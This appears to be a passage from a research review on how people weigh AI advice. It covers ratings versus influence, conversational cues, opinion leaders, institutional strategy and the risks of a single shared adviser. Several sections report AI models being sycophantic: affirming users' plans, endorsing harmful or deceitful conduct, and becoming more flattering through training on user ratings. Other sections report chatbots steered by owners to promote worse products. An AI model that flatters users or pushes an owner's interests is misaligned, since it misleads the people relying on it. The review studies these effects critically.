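The AI also seemed to give better advice. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from the human advisers, and explained its recommendations far more often. But the AI and the humans recommended much the same thing. When they suggested an amount to donate, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. This similarity may be why the AI was not more persuasive, even if people do judge the advice.

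Those similar amounts came about in different ways. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, outside any conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it adapted to what the other person wanted. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. Advice that endorses what someone already plans to do will rarely change their decision, even if they like the advice.

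The experiment shows that an adviser can earn much higher ratings without having more influence. It provides less evidence about how people would have treated an adviser who disagreed with them. It also doesn't establish that the AI had no effect, because the data only weakly favour the conclusion that people who talked to the AI gave as much as people who got no advice. The AI could have lowered donations by up to about £10.

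An AI that argues for one side can have some effect on donations. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), participants divided money among charitable appeals written by humans or language models. The models' appeals received 52.7% of the money donated, a small but statistically significant advantage. These appeals may have made a difference when the conversations did not because the request in a written appeal stays the same even if the reader seems reluctant.

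### When the source does matter

Sometimes people can't tell from an answer whether it is any good. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students were given news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model. They estimated what proportion of each article a human had written, saw another estimate and gave a final answer. They gave more weight to estimates from ChatGPT than to those from other students.

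An estimate that humans wrote 60% of an article contains no argument to assess, so the students had to rely on what they thought of its source. Those who had more confidence in a source beforehand relied on it more. The moral advice was different because a person can judge for herself whether to sell the laptop online, even if the advice gives no reasons.

The human adviser's expertise also mattered. In an additional experiment, some students gave more weight to estimates from linguistic experts than others gave to estimates from fellow students. Students relied on ChatGPT less in this experiment than in the main one, and reliance on the experts fell between those two levels. Fu and Hanaki think the drop in reliance on ChatGPT reflects changing beliefs about how well AI can detect machine-written text. A finding that people follow AI more than "humans" may depend on which humans the researchers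 chose. Students had good reason to prefer ChatGPT to their classmates, because its estimates were more accurate.

CTV News' *People more influenced by advice from AI than fellow humans* reports another such finding, from the University of British Columbia. The finding would count against this view only if the AI and the humans had given equally good advice. If each wrote their own advice, people may have followed the AI's because it was more persuasive.

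The adviser can matter more when people are close to them. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes an experiment in which people preferred to follow investment advice from a romantic partner over advice from an AI, mainly because they felt their partner cared about their financial well-being. This feeling influenced them more than the adviser's ability to analyse data. People don't have that feeling about an unknown philosopher like Frederick Shields, so an experiment that compares him with a chatbot may miss much of what makes people listen to other people.

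The source may also matter more when a decision affects the person making it. The American Marketing Association reports that people's preference for human advice weakens when a matter feels distant or has little to do with them. This could explain why labels made little difference in the moral experiments, which dealt with distant matters such as a stranger's laptop, but more in some research on health. But the investment experiments involved participants' own money, and AI advice still influenced them as much as human advice.

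Other experiments with real consequences have had mixed results. Maier and colleagues cite one in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI, and another, using economic games, in which people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it.

An AI's manner can also affect its influence. Rambler's *Неожиданный эффект*, a Russian news report, describes four experiments that Sidney Scott-Sharoni ran for a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Participants rated the more humanlike agents more highly but were less likely to change their answers to agree with them. This supports the claim that ratings are a poor guide to influence, but it counts against the claim that only the advice matters.

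People's existing opinions also affect whether an answer seems good enough. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 US adults chose what to do in an imagined personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. When an AI agreed with their reasoning, they became more confident. When it disagreed, their confidence did not fall significantly, but they rated the AI as more machine-like and less able to understand emotions. Some low ratings of AI may therefore result from people rejecting its advice, rather than cause them to reject it.

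This does not quite contradict Landes and colleagues, whose participants did move towards advice they disagreed with. The Michigan researchers measured confidence, and people can remain confident in a choice even as their view of what should be done shifts somewhat. But their finding suggests that people may accept a weak argument for their own side more readily than a strong one against it.

### What would refute this view

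The most direct test would give people identical advice about a decision of their own and vary only who they thought had written it. It would need to be much larger than the first experiment by Landes and colleagues to detect a modest difference. If the adviser's name changed people's decisions about as much as the content of the advice did, the view that people judge the advice and not the adviser would be wrong.

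Another test would use a chatbot that always sounds sensible but has often been wrong on the same kind of question. If people who knew its record rejected its next answer but accepted the same answer from a chatbot with a good record, they would be judging the adviser. Shaw and Nave's puzzles come close to this test. Participants given payment and feedback followed wrong advice less often but right advice slightly more often. If they had simply come to distrust the chatbot, they should have followed both less. But participants could find the chatbot's errors in these puzzles by checking carefully, so they did not have to rely on its record.

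People who reported more trust followed wrong advice more often in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and followed an AI's recommendations more often in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the general claim that trust predicts little is too strong. It could still hold for advice that people can assess for themselves. To refute this narrower claim, researchers would have to measure trust before giving any advice and show that it predicts who accepts an answer, even among people who think the answer is equally good.

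## What makes people trust an AI adviser

How much people trust an AI adviser depends on their general attitude towards machines, the situation, and their experience of using it. A woman with a cough may tend to trust software, but still trust a chatbot less about her lungs than about a train timetable. She may trust it even less if it got the timetable wrong last week.

She also picks up cues from the conversation, such as how friendly the chatbot is, how fast it answers and whether it agrees with her. A cue is worth using only if answers with it are right more often than answers without it.

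### Disposition and situation

How much people trust automated systems in general seems to matter only a little. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people, most of them under 26, between late 2022 and early 2024. They asked people about their general trust in automated systems, then described situations such as choosing between a navigation system's directions and those of the friend they were driving to see. People with more general trust were more willing to go with the machine in most situations, but the statistically significant correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, and the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in people's answers. The survey began in the month ChatGPT appeared, so the link could be different now that people have particular chatbots in mind.

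The adviser's role made a larger difference in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 121 people read replies from three AI advisers to everyday dilemmas. For six new tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job candidates, they then chose which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They refused all three in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting. They may have refused to let an AI act even when they expected it to do the task well. For example, someone may trust an AI to suggest wording for an apology but feel that she has to make the apology herself.

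### Conversational manner

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatty style makes people believe false claims. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

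People trusted the chatbot more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that a conversational style makes people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic", the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. But whether ginger treats cancer has nothing to do with detecting emotions, so people seem to have let how human the chatbot seemed affect their judgment of a medical fact.

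The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some had no way to check, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked the answer against evidence, which they either could press or had to press before continuing. The icon had little effect, and trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed it, but they may have been warier to begin with, so the people who had to press it provide better evidence that checking itself lowers trust.

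The experiment doesn't show whether a chatty style also makes people trust true answers more, because every answer was false. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. For some randomly chosen participants, the chatbot had a warm style. It began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

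When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. Doubling the odds would, for example, raise the share who agree from a third to a half. The effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

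It did not make them check less, which suggests that they weren't simply being careless. It also did not significantly lower their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many people who rejected its answer chose another wrong option. The statistical evidence for the result on wrong answers is only moderately strong, and the paper reports many comparisons, so the result could be due to chance. In Sidney Scott-Sharoni's experiments, people were less likely to change their answers to agree with more humanlike agents, which is another reason for caution.

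### Speed and apparent ease

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied how people judge an AI's confidence when the AI doesn't state it. In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. They rated how confident each seemed in its choices, from 0 to 100. Ratings were higher when the person or robot chose quickly and when the pattern was easier to see. Ratings averaged 55 for correct choices and 45 for wrong ones.

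These signs make sense for judging people, who tend to be surer when a task is easy and they are right. But participants also rated the robot as more confident than the person (54 against 46), although the researchers had generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way. Speed affected ratings of the robot more than ratings of the person. The robot may have seemed more confident because participants believed computers are good at such tasks. An algorithm also seemed more confident than a person when comparing countries' populations, but not significantly so when identifying emotions in faces.

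Apparent confidence may affect whether people take advice. In another experiment, 52 people made their own choice, saw the choice of a person or an algorithm, and could then change their minds. They were more willing to switch after seeing the algorithm's choice than the person's, although the algorithm was no more accurate. The advice was only "left" or "right", with no reasons for them to assess.

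A chatbot's speed is a poor guide to its accuracy. Speed depends on the model, the length of the answer and how busy the company's servers are. A quick reply may come from a smaller, weaker model, and some models take longer because they work through a problem before answering, which often gives better results.

People don't always take speed as a good sign. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes an experiment by Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov, in which 240 people used a chatbot that answered after two, nine or twenty seconds for tasks such as drafting text or evaluating a decision. People who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer, many of whom thought the chatbot had been "thinking". The delay did not significantly change how they used it. ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You*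 adds that trust remained high at every speed, and attributes the difference in ratings to the "effort heuristic", the habit of judging something's quality by how much effort seems to have gone into it.

Both findings can be right. A quick choice between two pictures suggests certainty, while a quick reply to a request for advice may suggest that the adviser hasn't thought about the question. Tan and Nov set the delays themselves, so a longer wait in their experiment was not evidence of a better answer.

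### Agreement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known research on agreement as a cue for trust. It was first released as a preprint, and the final version appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The final figures given here are from HealthDay (2026). The researchers gave 11 AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, more than 3,000 requests for advice and another 2,000 questions based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did, and endorsed harmful, deceitful or illegal conduct 47% of the time.

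In one case, someone found no bins in a park and left their rubbish hanging from a tree. The most popular Reddit reply said visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points. In the preprint, human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39% of the general requests, and the models' rate was 47 points higher, or about 86%. The Reddit comparison was a stricter test because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had voted against the writer, which set the human rate at zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

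An adviser that approves so readily gives people little information. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to have been right or wrong in a quarrel. Even if an AI endorsed everyone who was in the right and 51% of people who were in the wrong, its approval should raise her estimate that she was right from 50% to only about 66%, or 1/(1 + 0.51).

Cheng and colleagues also tested how such approval affects people. In one of the preprint's two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the writer to be wrong. They read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with Reddit. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic one endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. The table gives the difference that sycophancy made on seven-point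 scales, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Rating | Imagined dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the AI's response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

Participants in both experiments trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The final version, with more than 2,400 participants, reports the same pattern. Participants who used the sycophantic AI were also less willing to make amends, possibly because it was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

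The study compared an AI that sided with people to one that didn't, but it had no group without advice, so some of the difference may come from the second AI making people less sure of themselves. The researchers measured what people intended to do, so it is unclear how many apologies were never made. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less.

HealthDay reports that participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs as equally objective. The models seldom told people outright that they were right and mostly expressed approval in neutral, academic language. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a related experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. People grew suspicious when a chatbot moved towards their opinion and complimented them, but often found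 it more authentic when it moved towards their opinion in a neutral tone. People seem to notice flattery more easily than they notice an adviser changing its position to suit them.

### Choosing an adviser that disagrees

Park and colleagues' results suggest that people sometimes prefer an adviser that disagrees with them. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then considered dilemmas that each set two values against each other. The researchers treated the option that matched a participant's higher-scoring value as her "own" decision. One AI adviser recommended this decision and based its reasons on that value. Another recommended the same decision but based its reasons on the competing value. The third used her higher-scoring value to argue for the opposite decision.

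The third adviser shared the participant's reasons but not their decision. In one dilemma, participants chose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. To someone who put caring for others above achievement, this adviser recommended staying at home, reasoning that keeping up a friendship also means not overextending oneself. When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision, they picked this kind 40% of the time, the one that shared both their decision and their reasons 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time.

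This study seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' findings, but its researchers inferred each participant's decision from a questionnaire. Someone who values her friends highly may still want to stay at home and prepare, so the "disagreeing" adviser may have told her what she wanted to hear. Participants also saw three replies side by side, where an unexpected argument might stand out, and the advisers weren't criticising anything participants had done. When participants chose advisers for new tasks, they did not significantly favour any of the three. The study is therefore only weak evidence that people want an AI to contradict them.

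### How trust falls and recovers

Errors lower trust when people notice them, as Dietvorst and colleagues found with their statistical model.

Some of this loss of trust is reasonable, and so is a slow recovery. Suppose the woman with the cough thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right 60% of the time), and then learns that one of its answers was wrong. A mediocre chatbot is four times as likely to make a mistake (40% against 10%), so the chance that hers is good falls from 50% to 20%. Right answers raise that chance more slowly, because a good chatbot is only one and a half times as likely to give one (90% against 60%). After three right answers the chance is still only 46%, and a fourth raises it above 50%.

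People's ratings can recover faster than this. Landes and colleagues' participants rated the useless chatbot's advice very low, but a single sensible answer raised their rating to about neutral. They could see that the answer was sensible, but not how following it would turn out.

People can also keep an impression of an AI after its performance changes. In Colombatto and Fleming's last experiment, 57 people watched two algorithms choose between grainy images and saw whether each choice was correct. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both right 65% of the time and stopped showing the results. Participants still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident. Apparent confidence isn't the same as trust, but people who form an opinion of a chatbot could similarly keep it after the company replaces the underlying model.

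A user who never learns whether a chatbot's answers were right cannot calibrate her trust to how often it is right. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, whether the chatbot's first answer was right or wrong made no significant difference to people's agreement or accuracy, as one would expect if they could not tell which it was.

Trust can also grow without evidence of accuracy. If the woman counted ten answers as right just because they sounded sensible, she would go from 50% to 98% sure that her chatbot was a good one. She could also be misled by judging advice by its outcome. Many coughs clear up by themselves, so advice to wait will usually seem right afterwards, even if her symptoms called for a doctor.

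### Who trusts more

Whether people check a chatbot's answers seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In a study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of 199 participants visited a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. They also tended to use chatbots more often in daily life, although this doesn't show whether use leads to trust or the reverse.

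People with more trust agreed with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 1.7 times the odds of accepting a right answer, and twice the odds of accepting a wrong one, as someone with average trust. The researchers treat this trust as something people had before the experiment, but they measured it after the questions, so the experiment may have affected it.

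Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI and chatbots were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less likely to accept its answer when it was right. They did not check significantly more often, so they may have been better at recognising the kinds of mistakes chatbots make. But participants who felt familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with wrong answers, perhaps because the chatbot's plausible mistake matched something they half remembered.

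People who tend to defer to authority do not seem to extend that deference to machines. Milella and Cabitza found that people who cared more about respect for authority were slightly less inclined to want an AI involved in judging them in a criminal trial (a correlation of −0.11).

Strong personal values may make people less willing to use an AI adviser at all. Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how strongly they favoured one value over its rival. The lowest third refused to let any AI draft a reply to a friend in 16% of choices, compared with 41% for the highest third. This analysis was exploratory, and those who refused may have trusted the AI's competence but wanted to speak for themselves.

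None of these differences seems to protect people from flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy hardly changed when they accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI.

### Which cues mislead

Agreement is probably the most harmful of these cues, because it reassures people even when they are wrong. Warmth, a chatty style and speed are less directly harmful, but a company can change any of them without making the answers more accurate. Past results are a better guide, if the user knows them and the model hasn't changed since.

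Cheng and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to make their models less agreeable. People rate sycophantic answers more highly and want to return to the AI that gave them, and developers train models partly on users' ratings. This training can make a model more flattering, and so more trusted, without improving its advice.

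## Whether influence runs through a few trusted intermediaries

People who never use a chatbot may still follow AI advice, because a doctor or a sister asked a chatbot and passed on the answer. The effect of AI advice on society therefore depends on who consults it and who listens to them. It also depends on how many different advisers people use, because if everyone consults the same one, a single mistake can reach everyone.

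### The two-step flow

Sociologists faced a similar question about radio and newspapers in the 1940s. In a study published in 1944, Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, during a presidential campaign. Lazarsfeld's student Elihu Katz recalls in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that few voters changed their minds, and that those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers. These people seemed to follow the campaign in the media more closely than the voters did. Lazarsfeld's team called them opinion leaders, meaning people whom others consult and who pass on and interpret information. The team proposed that media influence reaches most people in two steps, through these leaders.

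The evidence for this was thin because voters classified themselves as givers or takers of advice, and nobody interviewed the people they talked to. Some later accounts also state the result more strongly than Katz does. For example, *The Two-Step Flow Theory in the Digital Age (2005–2025)* (2025), a review of about 60 studies that has not been peer-reviewed, reports that opinion leaders affected votes more than the media did.

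Katz and Lazarsfeld's study of Decatur, Illinois (1955), tried to interview both people in a conversation. Interviewers asked 718 women about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and for the names and addresses of the people they had talked to, so that they could approach those people too. Different people were influential on different subjects. For example, young women influenced older women's fashion choices, and husbands influenced their wives' politics. But the study still relied on what people said had influenced them, and it couldn't show what they would have done without the conversation.

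A later study by Coleman, Katz and Menzel measured behaviour by following a new antibiotic through four Midwestern towns. It used pharmacy records to date each doctor's first prescription and interviews to find out which colleagues each doctor was closest to. Doctors whom many colleagues named were the earliest to prescribe the drug, and doctors in the same clique tended to start at about the same time. They may have influenced each other or seen the same salesman. Doctors first heard of the drug from a salesman, then talked to colleagues, and used a journal article to confirm their view.

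Katz's own review of the early research, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), concluded that it had largely corroborated the hypothesis while refining it. His later retrospective listed many corrections: two steps are probably too few, people who lead in one conversation follow in another, influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors, and opinion leaders can also lead resistance to a new idea.

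### Easily influenced people

Even if some people influence their friends more than others do, they may not cause large changes in opinion. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested this by simulating 10,000 people, each of whom influenced a few others chosen at random. Each person adopted a new opinion once a large enough share of the people who influenced her had adopted it. In one set of simulations, that threshold averaged 18%. At 18%, someone influenced by five people changes her mind as soon as one of them does (20%), but someone influenced by six needs two of them to change first, because one in six is only 17%.

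Watts and Dodds converted one person in a simulated network to a new opinion, let it spread until it stopped, and repeated this many times with new networks. They defined "influentials" as the 10% who influenced the most people. When the average person influenced three others, influentials influenced about six, but opinions that started with influentials reached barely more people than average.

The number of connections in the network mattered much more. If there were too few, an opinion ran out of people to reach, and if there were too many, hardly anyone would change their mind because of a single contact. In between, almost anyone could start a large cascade, which spread mainly through people who could be persuaded by one contact.

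Influentials had a larger effect near the edges of this middle range, where large cascades were only just possible. They also mattered more when Watts and Dodds made influence very unequal, so that the most influential person reached 119 others instead of 12. In the sparsest of these unequal networks that allowed large cascades, influentials started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people. But cascades were less successful overall in the unequal networks, because easily influenced people had fewer others to pass the opinion on to.

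The simulations show that the two-step flow does not follow merely from the existence of opinion leaders. They don't show how opinion spreads in any real town, because Watts and Dodds had little data on real networks of influence and had to assume their structure. Watts and Dodds also excluded newspaper columnists, television personalities and popular bloggers, whose influence they regarded as a different subject. A chatbot has more in common with these media figures than with a well-informed neighbour. The most influential person in the simulations directly reached about 1% of the population, whereas about half of US adults use chatbots. Advice from a chatbot can therefore have a large effect even if nobody passes it on.

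Research on social media has not settled whether influence runs through a few intermediaries either. According to *The Two-Step Flow Theory in the Digital Age*, messages often pass through several people, who may alter them, but people also find much of their information directly through search engines. A small number of influential accounts, some of them automated, amplify false content. Online influence may therefore be more concentrated for some kinds of content than for others.

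### Advice from AI through doctors and other trusted people

AI advice could reach many people through professionals they trust. Far more US adults get health information from doctors and other professionals than from AI. If most doctors consulted a chatbot before advising patients, more people might get its advice through their doctors than from the chatbot itself.

Doctors use an AI's suggestions when they see them. In the study of rare blood diseases, junior doctors no longer scored significantly below specialists once both had seen a model's suggestions. This is good for the junior doctors' patients when the model is right. But if seeing the same list makes doctors' opinions more alike, a second opinion is worth less. The study was too small to establish how far this happens. Because the researchers supplied the suggestions, it also does not show how often doctors ask for them in ordinary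 practice.

The antibiotic study suggests that a chatbot might influence one stage of a decision and a doctor another. The woman with the cough might first learn from a chatbot that a lasting cough needs attention, then talk to her sister, and act only when a doctor agrees. If she were asked which of them influenced her most, her answer would oversimplify how she decided.

AI's influence also reaches people through journalists and officials' aides. If an aide asks a chatbot to explain a proposed law and copies a mistake into a minister's briefing, the mistake can affect everyone affected by the minister's decision, including people who distrust AI. They could not reject the AI's advice because they would not know the minister had received it.

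### The assistant as opinion leader

A chatbot can also take the opinion leader's place by selecting and interpreting what other sources have published. In the presentation *Health Communication AI as the Newest Form of Opinion Leader*, Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks (2024) propose using AI this way to spread health information. They argue that AI can respond with empathy, in real time, and to far more people than human opinion leaders could.

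Their own account of opinion leaders raises a difficulty. They attribute the influence of social media personalities partly to membership in the communities they influence, and an AI isn't a member of those communities. Katz's classic criteria raise the same problem. He defined opinion leaders by the values they represent, the number of people they know and what they know about a subject (Harff, Stehr and Schmuck, 2025, *Revisiting opinion leadership in the digital realm*). A chatbot has wide knowledge and many contacts, but it isn't clear whose values it represents.

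Harff and colleagues classify opinion leaders by two further traits, their status and how personally they communicate. A friend talks with each person individually but reaches few people, while a film star reaches millions but seldom replies. Social media influencers fall in between, because they share details of their lives and answer followers as a group, through polls and live chats. A chatbot falls outside this scale, because it reaches as many people as a film star and still replies to each of them separately. Chatbots could be more persuasive than influencers if closeness comes from this exchange, as Harff and colleagues argue, but they should be less persuasive if it comes from sharing a social position or a life story.

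An opinion leader's followers can usually ask her where she got her information, but chatbot users can find this out only if the chatbot names real sources and they look at them. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, chatbots seldom gave a web address. Some participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment consulted only AI tools, so they did not see what those tools left out.

This gives companies and campaigners a reason to write for the chatbot as well as for the public. USC Annenberg's *Dancing the New Two-Step*, an essay by Robert Kozinets and Ulrike Gretzel written when Google's chatbot was called Bard, advises public relations professionals to treat AI as an audience. They call this "artificial intelligence optimization", after the older practice of adapting web pages to rank highly in search engines. If it works, a chatbot's users may receive publicity material presented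 as neutral advice, even if the chatbot's owner has no stake in the matter.

### Checking an institution's advice with a personal AI

People can also use a chatbot to check what a bank, an employer or a hospital has told them. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, built a mathematical model of how an institution might respond. In the model, the institution wants the person's decision to match a target. It knows how likely she is to consult her AI and what the AI will say, but it must make its recommendation without knowing whether she will consult the AI this time.

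Suppose a pension provider wants an employee to save 10% of her pay, and her chatbot recommends 6%. She has no firm view of her own and trusts the two equally, so she follows the provider if she doesn't ask the chatbot and takes the midpoint if she does. If the provider knew that she would ask, it could recommend 14%, and the midpoint would be exactly 10%. But if she then didn't ask, she would save 14%. The provider's best recommendation therefore depends on how likely she is to ask:

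| Chance that she asks the AI | Provider recommends | She saves, if she doesn't ask | She saves, if she asks | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | n/a | 0 |
| 50% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 8.4% | 1.6 |
| 67% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 8.7% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 14% | n/a | 10% | 0 |

The loss is the average squared distance between what she saves and the provider's target. The general formula is

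loss = [p(1 − p)t² / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p)] × (target − AI's recommendation)²

where p is the chance that she consults the AI. Her trust in the AI relative to everything else, t, is the weight she gives the AI divided by the combined weight of the institution's advice and her own prior opinion. In the example, t is 1.

The provider exaggerates more as AI use becomes more common, but its loss rises and then falls. The loss is largest when p = (1 + t)/(2 + t), which is two-thirds in the example and never less than a half. In Pew's June survey, 15% of US adults said they ask chatbots whether to go to a doctor. That share isn't quite the same quantity as p, but it suggests that AI use is still well below the level at which health advisers would lose most.

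The loss is the institution's, not the employee's. If 10% is the right amount for her to save, both are worse off when she misses that target. If the institution chose 10% because it earns higher fees that way, she may be better off when the chatbot leads her to save less. Liu and Sinchaisri allow the target to be either the truth or the institution's own goal.

Their result is theoretical, with no data on how institutions behave. It assumes that the employee takes the provider's figure as an honest estimate, but an employee who learned that the provider says 14% when it means 10% would start to discount its advice. It also assumes that the provider can predict the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. That is plausible for a general question about saving, but less so if the employee's chatbot knows about her debts.

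Law or professional ethics may also prevent an institution from exaggerating. Liu and Sinchaisri consider an institution that keeps its recommendation fixed and decides whether to pay for something that makes people trust it more, such as a certificate. Wider use of AI makes this spending less worthwhile if the AI brings people close to the institution's target, and more worthwhile if it leads them far enough away. A hospital would gain less from a campaign to build trust if its patients got sound advice from chatbots than if they arrived misinformed.

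### One wrong answer for everybody

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an adviser who is wrong 10% of the time. On average, 100 of them will get wrong advice, whether they ask different advisers or the same one. If they all have different advisers who err independently, the number will fall between 81 and 119 about 95% of the time. If they all get the same answer from one adviser, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets wrong advice and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

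Sharing a single adviser may make little difference to private decisions that don't affect anyone else, and the adviser's owner can correct a mistake for everyone at once. It matters a great deal for collective decisions, because 100 mistaken voters out of 1,000 will rarely change the result of an election, but all 1,000 will. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. Disagreement between independent advisers gives people a reason to look further, but people who have all received the same wrong answer will confirm it for each other.

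Intermediaries can reduce the harm from an AI's mistakes if they judge its advice independently. Suppose 1,000 people see 50 doctors, all of whom consult the same AI, and each doctor has an even chance of spotting its mistake. When the AI is wrong, about 500 patients will get wrong advice instead of all 1,000. But doctors who discuss the case with one another, or check the answer in the same textbook, may all miss the same mistake.

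Using several AI models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose someone asks two models a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and they agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is about 1.2%. If one model is wrong half the time the other is, the chance is about 5.6%. The second opinion still helps, but much less than the user might think.

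There is some evidence that models from different companies share weaknesses. For example, all three of the newer models in Marcoccia and colleagues' test got a question about a film wrong. But six questions chosen to be difficult for AI are too few to estimate how often models make mistakes together when giving ordinary advice.

Cheng and colleagues' results on flattery are more relevant to advice, because models from competing companies shared a tendency to endorse users. In the earlier example of the quarrel, one model's approval raised the woman's estimate of the chance that she was right to about 66%. Approval from a second model should raise it to 79% if the two models flatter people independently of each other, but should leave it at 66% if they flatter the same people.

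Flattery can also lead a chatbot to give different users different answers, such as telling a husband and wife that each was right. In that case, it will leave all 1,000 people with the disagreements they already had and make each of them more confident, rather than mislead them all in the same direction.

It is hard to tell how concentrated AI advice is from the number of chatbots, because different brands may run on the same model. The participants who tested "AdviceAI" for Landes and colleagues were using GPT-4o without knowing it, and anyone who asked ChatGPT for a second opinion at the time might have been consulting the same model twice. ChatGPT has so many users that a flaw in its advice could affect a very large number of people, but its user count does not show its share of all AI advice, and some of its users also consult other assistants.

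### What an owner can change

A company that owns an assistant can change its advice to all of its users at once. In experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Landes and colleagues, the researchers made GPT-4o give bad answers simply by instructing it to. An owner could just as easily have an assistant list certain products first or draw on certain publishers, and could sell those positions to advertisers.

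In the index fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the share of people choosing the better fund fell by almost 30 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. If the effect were the same among 1,000 people using one such chatbot, nearly 300 of them would end up with the worse fund because the chatbot's owner decided to promote it. If they were spread evenly over ten chatbots and only one promoted the worse fund, the number would be nearly 30.

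These figures come from an experiment in which people chose between two fictional funds while a chatbot argued for one of them. Reordering a list would probably have a smaller effect, but it would also be harder for users to notice. Telling people about the owner's interest may not help much, since doing so did not weaken the chatbot's influence in that experiment.

Competition may not limit an assistant's influence, because users may not recognise its bad advice and switch to another. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research group Forethought, describes a risk it calls "trust lock-in", in which people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre assistant that arrives early could therefore keep its position, especially if it recommends itself and disparages its rivals. Forethought presents this as a possibility, not a finding about existing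 products. Its main proposed remedy is to make assistants easy for outsiders to audit. The organisations with enough money to build the best tools may not have the best incentives, so it suggests that smaller public-interest organisations concentrate on testing those tools and publishing the results.

### Could trusted advisers help societies agree?

Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that a widely shared source of advice could help humanity avoid a catastrophe. His example is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems and progress accelerates out of control. He sets three conditions: people must trust and consult AI advisers, the advisers must deserve this trust by using reliable methods for finding out what is true, and they must share enough of those methods that people and advisers can trust one another's reasoning.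 If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, such advisers would warn everyone against it, and people could act together on the warning.

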